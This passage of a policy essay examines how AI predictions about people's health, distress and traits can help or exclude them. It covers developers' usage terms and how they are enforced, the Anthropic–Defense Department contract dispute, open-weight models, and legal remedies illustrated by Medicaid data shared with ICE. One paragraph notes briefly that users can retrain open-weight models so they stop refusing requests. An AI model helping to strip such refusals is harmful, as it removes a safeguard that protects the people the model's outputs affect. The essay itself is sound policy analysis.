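Suppose a model with an AUC of 0.76 scores 10,000 people of the same age, 200 of whom will develop a certain disease. If risk scores follow bell curves, a cut-off that flags a tenth of the people who will stay healthy (980) also flags about 78 of the 200. The model's precision, the share of flagged people who will develop the disease, is then about 7 per cent. A clinic could reasonably offer all 1,058 a scan, if the scan is cheap and safe. A life insurer could also use the list profitably without knowing which 78 will fall ill, because the average risk of the people on it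 is more than three times that of the whole group.

The developers hope such models will help personalise care and plan health services, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. They also warn that Delphi-2M reflects biases in its training data and should not guide medical decisions without further validation, Nature Asia reports. An insurer could get nearly all the model's inputs from an ordinary application form, which asks about past illnesses, weight, smoking and drinking. The Canadian and Australian bans on using genetic tests would not apply, because Delphi-2M does not require DNA.

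### One warning sign, several readers

To protect ChatGPT's users, OpenAI estimates whether they are under 18 and looks for signs of distress. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15 per cent of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The chatbot is supposed to encourage them to seek help, and parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can get an alert.

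Recognising that someone is writing about suicide is much easier than predicting a suicide, which the models that Spittal and colleagues reviewed did badly. But detection still produces many false alarms. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are writing about suicide, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 1,350 of the 1,500 and 9,985 others, so only about 12 per cent of its flags are correct. The 9,985 lose a few seconds seeing a crisis line number that they did not need.

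The same list would do far more harm elsewhere. A life insurer could refuse all 11,335 people or charge them more, an employer could pass them over for promotion, and the police could send officers to their homes. The people the detector identified correctly would be harmed too, and others would learn from their example to keep quiet. A chatbot can help people in distress only if they are willing to describe it, so using the list to exclude people would also make the chatbot less able to help. Congress passed GINA, the American genetic discrimination law, for a similar reason.

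OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might refer a conversation to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious harm to other people, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. The policy clearly separates two uses of the same monitoring, but OpenAI set it and can change it, as Allegheny County can change its promise to parents.

An employer would not need OpenAI's list. A company that gives its staff a chatbot may be able to keep their conversations, and a manager could paste them into any capable model and ask who seems depressed or about to resign. The American law on consumer reports would probably not help the staff, because no outside agency would have sold a report about them. The EU's ban on reading emotions at work would probably not help either, because it does not cover written text.

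### What the developers' terms forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict such requests in their terms. ConductAtlas reproduces the relevant OpenAI clauses as they stood in July 2026. Gizmodo quotes Anthropic's clauses on policing and surveillance, and Anthropic has published further examples for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Google's limits are in its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*.

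| Developer | Predictions and uses that the terms forbid |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Classifying people by behaviour or personal traits, including "inferring sensitive attributes"; inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons; predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personal traits |
| Anthropic | Tracking a person's location, "emotional state" or communications without consent; making decisions on criminal justice applications; using agents to build profiles based on protected or sensitive characteristics |
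| Google | Tracking or monitoring people without consent; automated decisions that seriously harm someone's rights in areas such as employment, insurance and welfare, if no human supervises them |

OpenAI's clauses closely follow the EU's bans, including the exception for medical and safety reasons. But they apply to customers everywhere, so an American school that used OpenAI's models to monitor pupils' moods would break the terms without breaking any EU law. Anthropic says it continues to restrict surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring, while allowing police to use its models for suitable back-office and analytical work. An earlier version of its policy named predictive policing and social scoring as forbidden uses.

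A determined deployer could get around each set of terms. Google's clause on automated decisions requires human supervision, which an insurer could provide on paper by having an employee approve each refusal. Anthropic's rule on tracking requires consent, which a worker may have given by signing an employment contract. OpenAI's clause on crime has the same loophole for police as the EU ban, because it includes the word "solely".

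The terms also bind customers rather than the developer. OpenAI forbids customers to infer sensitive attributes, while it estimates its own users' ages. This is easy to defend if the purpose is to protect children, but customers cannot check OpenAI's purpose.

### How a developer enforces its terms

Developers enforce their terms partly through the model itself. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that companies often filter their training data to remove content related to forbidden uses, and then train the model to refuse certain requests. Developers also monitor how customers use their models. Google says it uses automated systems and human review to find misuse. A developer that finds a breach can close the customer's account.

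These methods work best when a request is obviously harmful, such as one for instructions to make a weapon. A novelist, a market researcher, a landlord and a stalker could all use the same words to ask for an estimate of the age and income of whoever wrote some posts. NIH at least has a signed application and a university it can hold responsible, while the developer may have only a user's email address and payment card details.

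Companies have published some of the cases of misuse they caught. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug the code of a surveillance tool. The users said the tool scanned Western social media for posts about protests against China and sent reports to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning another account, apparently linked to a Chinese government body. Its user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to give early warning of journeys by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. This would have been a clear exclusionary use, because forecasts about members of an ethnic group could have led to police action against them.

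Outsiders cannot verify much of this. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and readers do not see the conversations or learn how many similar accounts it missed. OpenAI also could not confirm that anyone had built the systems its users described. The reports show that the company sometimes enforces its rules, but readers cannot estimate from them how often it does.

Complaints from customers are better evidence in one respect, because the developer does not write them. Gizmodo, citing the news site Semafor, reported that American law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's limits on surveillance, and that this had annoyed the Trump administration. Such complaints suggest that the limits affected the agencies' work.

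### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A powerful customer can also try to have the terms removed. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans.

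Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws this account from a later court opinion. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

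Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and pointed out that this is illegal. On that view, the dispute was about who decides how the military may use the software. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the armed forces face too much uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander needs to know before an operation starts whether the software will work.

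Limiting a model to lawful uses restricts less than it may seem to. American agencies have bought location records and other personal data from data brokers without a warrant. A model that can infer a person's job, home town and habits from scattered records makes those purchases far more revealing. An "any lawful use" clause could therefore permit what many people would call mass surveillance. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Guariglia (2026) argues that limits on surveillance should come from Congress and not from a company's contracts, although the foundation, a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court.

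Anthropic went to court in both California and Washington, because the government had acted under two different laws. The results so far conflict:

| Court | Ruling | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, California (Judge Rita Lin) | August 2026: set aside the designation, finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" | In effect when the Washington court ruled |
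| Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | 25 September 2026: upheld the department's parallel designation by two votes to one | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The majority in Washington accepted that the department had grounds to doubt Claude's reliability in military use, given the model's limits and the unresolved dispute over its contract, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces its own limits is not a supply-chain risk under the law. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* dates the request for a rehearing to 13 October. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case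 Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear the case. Morse noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court had to decide whether a developer should set limits on surveillance. Whatever the outcome, Anthropic's clause could stop the department only from using Claude. The department cancelled its contracts and remained free to buy a model from any company that would accept the department's terms.

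### When anyone can download the model

A developer can enforce its terms while it keeps the model on computers it controls, because every request passes through them. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* explains that anyone can then download, run and build on the model. The developer no longer sees the requests and cannot close a user's account. A user with some technical skill can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests.

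A licence can still forbid certain uses. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* covers Google's medical models and any models derived from them, and its prohibitions include tracking people without their consent. But if a hospital or an insurer broke the policy while running a model on its own machines, Google would have to find out and then go to court to enforce it. The Chinese surveillance tool that OpenAI reported in February 2025 appeared to run on a version of Llama, a model whose weights Meta had released. OpenAI could ban the people who were debugging the tool's code, but nobody could withdraw the model the tool used to read posts.

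Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Analysts usually measure the gap by finding the earliest closed model that matched an open model's score and counting the months between them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and had shrunk to two to three and a half months by mid-2026. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and its earlier comparison found an average of three.

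The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones, but by eight to ten months on those whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model for tests they have seen, which would raise its scores on public benchmarks.

The size of the gap between open and closed models hardly matters for inferring personal traits, because GPT-4 could already do this in 2023. By December 2024, the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 had matched Claude 3 Opus, a closed model released a year after GPT-4. An employer that doesn't want any developer to see its questions about staff can therefore download a model that is good enough to answer them. Any limit on what the employer asks then has to come from the laws that apply to employers.

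## Should the rule fall on the prediction, the use or the institution?

Suppose a legislature wants to stop employers from asking a chatbot which of their staff seem depressed. It could forbid anyone to make the prediction. It could allow the prediction but forbid managers to use it when they decide on pay and promotion. It could require employers to act in their workers' interests whenever they handle such information. Or it could make jobs and health cover so secure that a prediction of depression would do a worker little harm. All four approaches have defenders, and each has a serious difficulty.

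### Banning the prediction

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) objects to the whole class of systems in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and someone makes a decision about that person because of the prediction. The researchers found 47 examples and studied eight closely, including Allegheny County's tool for screening reports of child abuse and the Navigate software for university advisers. The eight also include ImpactPro, which picks patients for extra medical care, so the criticism covers predictions used to help people as well as those used to exclude them.

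Wang and colleagues judge these systems by what their developers promise, usually accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They find seven flaws that better engineering cannot easily fix.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student is likely to drop out because the family is moving, so tutoring will not help |
| The model predicts a stand-in for what matters | ImpactPro looks for patients with the greatest needs by predicting their medical costs, which are lower for people with poor access to care |
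| The training data come from a different population | Some American courts use a bail tool although violent reoffending there is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's data |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, has 137 facts about each defendant but does about as well as a model with two |
| Groups with different base rates get different errors | No well-calibrated score can give both groups the same rate of false alarms |
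| People cannot challenge the result | Defendants cannot correct wrong information that COMPAS uses about them |
| People adapt to the score | A proposed rule for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age |

Wang and colleagues' most persuasive argument is a thought experiment. A fictional American state abolishes its minimum driving age and gives a licence to anyone who passes a driving test, provided a model rates them as unlikely to crash. Teenagers from poor neighbourhoods fail more often, some families move house to improve their children's scores, and those who fail cannot find out why. Most readers will think this is a bad idea. They argue that similar systems for jobs and loans seem more reasonable only because people are used to them.

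Their conclusion is milder than their title. They want developers to justify a system before anyone uses it, instead of campaigners having to prove harm afterwards, and they list 27 questions for developers to answer. They accept that the stakes matter, since a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday does little damage. They also think a system that imposes burdens, such as jail before trial, needs a stronger justification than one that offers opportunities.

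The objections so far depend on the systems working badly, but the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman has one that could also apply to an accurate system. Hellman argues that it is wrong to classify people in a way that demeans them, treating some as less worthy of respect than others. A society's history and customs help determine which classifications do this. Seating pupils by race is demeaning, for example, while seating them alphabetically is not. The Pasco sheriff's manual, which described children on a list as destined for crime, probably fails this test even if some of its forecasts were right. However, people disagree about what is demeaning, as they did over which research NIH should call stigmatizing.

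The harder problem for any ban is that somebody still has to choose. Suppose the invented district, where 100 of 1,000 pupils will fail mathematics, can pay for 150 tutors. The model would send tutors to 60 of the pupils who will fail, while a lottery among all 1,000 would reach about 15. Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery, which draws at random from everyone who meets a minimum standard. If the district drew from the 300 pupils with the lowest marks last year, and 80 of the pupils who will fail were among them, it would reach about 40. The partial lottery makes up much of the difference, but only because last year's marks also predict who will fail.

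Their definition covers only future outcomes, so it also leaves out many inferences that general-purpose AI makes easy, such as a chatbot's guess that an employee is depressed today.

### Restricting the use

Many privacy laws give extra protection to sensitive kinds of data, such as health records. Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, calls this a fundamental mistake because the nature of the data does not show how much harm they can do. Solove argues that nearly all personal data now count as sensitive, because anyone with modern tools can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones, and that the law should match protections to the harm and risk involved.

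*Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014) describes a retailer that worked out which of its customers were pregnant. Analysts studied what the few customers on its baby shower registry bought, looking for patterns that would identify others. The shop could therefore identify a pregnant woman who had never told it she was pregnant. Asking for her consent to collect "pregnancy data" would not have protected her, since the shop never collected any from her.

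A rule about use can cover a prediction whatever data it is based on. A law that forbids insurers to charge more because of a person's risk of a disease applies whether the insurer learned of the risk from DNA, a shopping list or a chatbot. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, by contrast, does not cover an estimate of the same risk from age, weight and smoking.

Others have gone further and proposed regulating the use of data instead of its collection. In 2014 a council of scientific advisers to the US president wrote that policy should focus more on "actual uses of big data and less on its collection and analysis", a passage that Bedoya and Vladeck quote. Craig Mundie of Microsoft made a similar argument that year. The approach is attractive because researchers and companies could keep gathering data whose benefits nobody can foresee, and the law would apply only to uses that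 could hurt someone.

Schneier (2014), in *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions*, calls the push to regulate the use of data instead of its collection a lobbying effort by American business. He guesses that companies prefer rules about use because they can gradually loosen those rules once they have the data, while data they never collected are much harder to get. He points to an essay by the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle on why the law should cover both collection and use. Solove does not really disagree, since his proposal also covers collection and transfer, but he would make the limits depend on the risk.

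Schneier's objection applies even to a company that sincerely promises to use data for only one purpose, because it may later face a new owner, a falling share price or a subpoena. Rules about use are also hard to enforce because the forbidden act often happens inside the deployer's office.

### Binding the institution

A patient who gives a clinic her address expects it to send her appointment letters, not to give the address to a debt collector, even if nobody mentioned debt collectors. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why sharing it with the collector would be wrong. Each social setting has norms for who may share what information, about whom, with whom and on what terms, and a transfer violates privacy when it breaks those norms. On this view, the address is neither private nor public in itself.

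With a similar aim, the legal scholar Jack Balkin argues that companies holding large amounts of personal data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties comparable to those of doctors and lawyers. The law requires doctors and lawyers to act loyally towards the people who depend on them and not to use confidences against them. Such a duty could cover uses of data that no legislator had thought of, whereas a list of forbidden uses goes out of date.

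Both ideas give a reason to treat READI's outreach workers differently from police officers who hold the same records. They also depend on the institution staying as it was when people trusted it, but a hospital can be sold and a government department can get a new minister.

### Medicaid records and immigration enforcement

Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, shows how quickly an institution's aims can change. According to the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a policy since at least 2013 of not using Medicaid data to enforce immigration law. The government told patients about this policy. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees the programme, also told the public that it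 used personal information only to run health care programmes.

In June 2025 CMS began giving Medicaid data to ICE. *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse) reports that a formal agreement in July gave ICE access to databases covering more than 78 million people. ICE mainly wanted current addresses. Fortune (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, describes ELITE, a Palantir tool that draws on Medicaid data to map people ICE might deport and gives a "confidence score" for each person's current address. The score is a prediction about where someone lives, made from records the person supplied to get medical care.

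The government mainly argued that it wanted only facts it was already entitled to know, because immigrants must generally report details such as their address to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE. It gave "little to no weight" to the hopes of people living in the country unlawfully that Medicaid would keep their addresses from ICE. State Medicaid officials and health care providers had also relied on the promise. They told the court that immigrants were leaving Medicaid out of fear and using less emergency and preventive care, which left hospitals with unpaid bills.

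A group of states led by California sued, and by December 2025 there were 22 of them. Judge Vince Chhabria's rulings cover only data from those states.

| Date | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2025 | ICE may not use the states' Medicaid data for immigration enforcement | The agencies had reversed a policy that people relied on without a reasoned process |
| 29 December 2025 | CMS may share six basic facts about people living in the country unlawfully, and nothing else | Federal law entitles DHS to those facts, but the government's policy on other data was "totally unclear" |
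| Late May 2026 | CMS must pause the sharing | Officials admitted that CMS had shared more than the December order allowed |
| 3 September 2026 | ICE may not have data on people with valid visas | The judge was clarifying whom the December order protects |

The August ruling faulted the agencies for sharing the data without considering the effect on Medicaid or on the people who had believed them. Chhabria wrote that nothing seemed "categorically unlawful" about immigration officials getting information from a health agency, and that several statutes might require it. The agencies produced written explanations in November. In the December order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Chhabria called these documents "hardly masterpieces" but accepted them for the six basic facts. In August he had also doubted whether CMS could have kept its policy if DHS had objected,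 so patients may have relied for years on a promise that the agency had no power to keep.

The December order allowed CMS to share only citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. If CMS could not separate these from protected information, it could not share them at all. Nine days later, CMS sent ICE a dataset on millions of people, including people living in the country legally. Another dataset, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens.

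The states spent more than two months trying to find out what CMS had shared. According to the State of California's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), the government answered in February that ICE was "still trying to wrap its arms around" difficult cases in the data and that no officer had used the data in an operation. Adlin (2026) reported in *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* that the government agreed on 30 April to stop using the states' data until the judge clarified his order.

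More breaches came to light in July. Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* that CMS accidentally sent ICE the same dataset again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE said it deleted the file without using it for enforcement. A wider search then found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January data. ICE had also sent that data to Palantir in a Microsoft Teams chat, and later asked the company to delete the file. Palantir did not immediately respond when Joffe-Block asked whether it had done so.

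The scope of the December order was still unsettled after the September hearing. Chhabria doubted that ICE should get data on people with temporary protection from deportation and told the two sides to work out an agreement, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. People elsewhere may have less protection. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that a federal judge in New York refused to block the federal health department's plan to share aid recipients' information with DHS and other agencies, because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm.

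Supporters of fiduciary duties can fairly reply that CMS had no such duty. It had made a promise, and a statute favored sharing the data. If Congress had required CMS to keep patients' addresses from other agencies, the administration would have needed a public vote in Congress to share them. That would protect patients much more than a policy on a website, although legislatures also vote for data sharing, as the Dutch parliament did when it approved the SyRI fraud system.

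### Lowering the stakes

People would worry less about a prediction if a bad one could not do them much harm. Wang and colleagues make this point about scarcity and suggest that societies redesign institutions so that everyone eligible can benefit. The point also fits Harden's proposal to arrange society as if nobody knew which genes they would be born with.

In the earlier insurance example, with 900 low-risk and 100 high-risk customers, low-risk customers pay $4,000 and high-risk customers pay $14,000 if the insurer may use everyone's genetic score. If everyone has to join at one price, they all pay $5,000. A high score then doesn't raise a person's price, so insurers have no reason to look for it. The 900 low-risk customers cover the difference, each paying $1,000 more than they would if the price were based on their own risk.

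Lowering the stakes in this way does not require inspectors to read anyone's emails, and it also helps people whom an institution has judged badly without using an algorithm. But it is expensive and slow, and while a government can make losing a job less frightening, it can do little to soften a prison sentence, deportation or the loss of a child to foster care.

Medicaid lowers the stakes of illness for poor people. But to run it, the government had to gather addresses, health records and immigration status for tens of millions of people, and those records became useful to ICE. A scheme open to every resident could hold less sensitive information because it would not need to record immigration status, though it would still need people's addresses.

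### What would settle the disagreement

The four approaches rest partly on different values, but also on different beliefs about how institutions behave.

| Approach | When it makes most sense |
|---|---|
| Ban the prediction | The list that helps people is the same one that harms them, the help achieves little, and someone is likely to misuse the list |
| Restrict the use | The help works, and outsiders can find out how the deployer uses the list |
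| Bind the institution | Its duties would survive a change of government, owner or budget |
| Lower the stakes | Voters will pay for it, and money or public services can make up for the harm |

Helping people sometimes requires the same capability as excluding them, but not always. A school can use the same ranked list of pupils to offer tutoring or to fill a lower class. Harden's comparison of schools needs no such list, so a rule could allow it while forbidding schools to score pupils. With addresses, the two uses can't be separated, because any address that lets a clinic post someone a letter also lets an officer find their home.

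The evidence that predictions lead to useful help is mixed. Wisconsin's high-risk label may have had no effect, and the jobs programme in Chicago had its clearest results among men whom outreach workers had recommended. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, whose many authors include all four who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, points out that Wisconsin never told schools how to act on its scores. If that was the problem, giving schools a plan might make the predictions worth having, but if students were dropping out for reasons that schools cannot affect, banning the predictions would sacrifice very little benefit.

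Purpose drift is common enough to plan for but not inevitable. Pasco's sheriff used school records in ways his contract did not allow. In the six years since Allegheny County began Hello Baby, however, nobody has documented a case of the county using its newborn scores in an investigation. The lack of documented cases is encouraging only if someone outside the county would know about a breach.

Whether anyone detects a violation depends on who can see the evidence. A job applicant can see a form that asks about a grandmother's cancer, but not what a manager asks a model running on the company's own computers. In the Medicaid case, 22 state governments with lawyers and a court order struggled to learn what ICE had received, and an individual patient would have had little chance of finding out. The National Health Law Program (2026), which brought its own lawsuit in April, alleges that the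 agencies have still not disclosed the full extent of the sharing.

### When a penalty deters

A simple condition shows why detection matters so much. A rule deters an institution that cares only about money if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 applicants of the same age, 200 of whom will develop a certain disease. Its policy pays $100,000 on diagnosis, so, leaving aside costs and interest, it charges each person $2,000. The law forbids it to use AI forecasts of illness, but it secretly uses a model as accurate as the disease model in the earlier example. It refuses the 1,058 people the model flags, 78 of whom would have fallen ill.

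The insurer avoids $7.8 million in claims and loses about $2.1 million in premiums, so it gains about $5.7 million. To deter it, the penalty has to exceed $114 million if regulators catch one such insurer in 20, or $11.4 million if they catch half. A penalty of $15 million, the total ChoicePoint paid in its 2006 settlement, would deter the insurer only if the chance of detection were above 38 per cent. Damages of $1,000 for each person refused, the most that people can claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act without proving a loss, would come to $1.06 million, which is less than the gain even if detection were certain.

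Legislators can therefore make a rule effective by raising the fine, making breaches easier to find, or reducing the gain from breaking it. For example, an insurer that must accept everyone at one price gains nothing from a forecast. Raising the fine works only up to a point, because courts may hesitate to impose very large fines, and a small company can go bankrupt long before it has paid $114 million.

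The calculation leaves out competition between insurers. If rivals break the rule, the 1,058 people they refuse will apply elsewhere, and an insurer that obeys the rule and accepts them all at $2,000 each will lose $5.7 million. The pressure to cheat therefore grows as more companies do it. But many managers obey laws even when they are unlikely to be caught breaking them, because they think it right or because a single employee could expose them. Losing customers' trust can also cost a company more than the fine.

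Public agencies fit the condition badly. ICE does not sell anything, and a fine would only move money within the government. In April, Chhabria threatened that officials who could not be careful enough would lose the data altogether. That threat has some force because ICE values the addresses it may lawfully receive, but losing the data would leave an agency no worse off than if it had never had access.

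The condition also assumes that the institution chooses to break the rule. The government says that CMS sent the dataset to ICE a second time by mistake. A penalty can make officials more careful, but it cannot undo a mistake once copies exist. In July an ICE official told the court that the agency would delete any more copies it found, but that confirming it had found every version was technically difficult.
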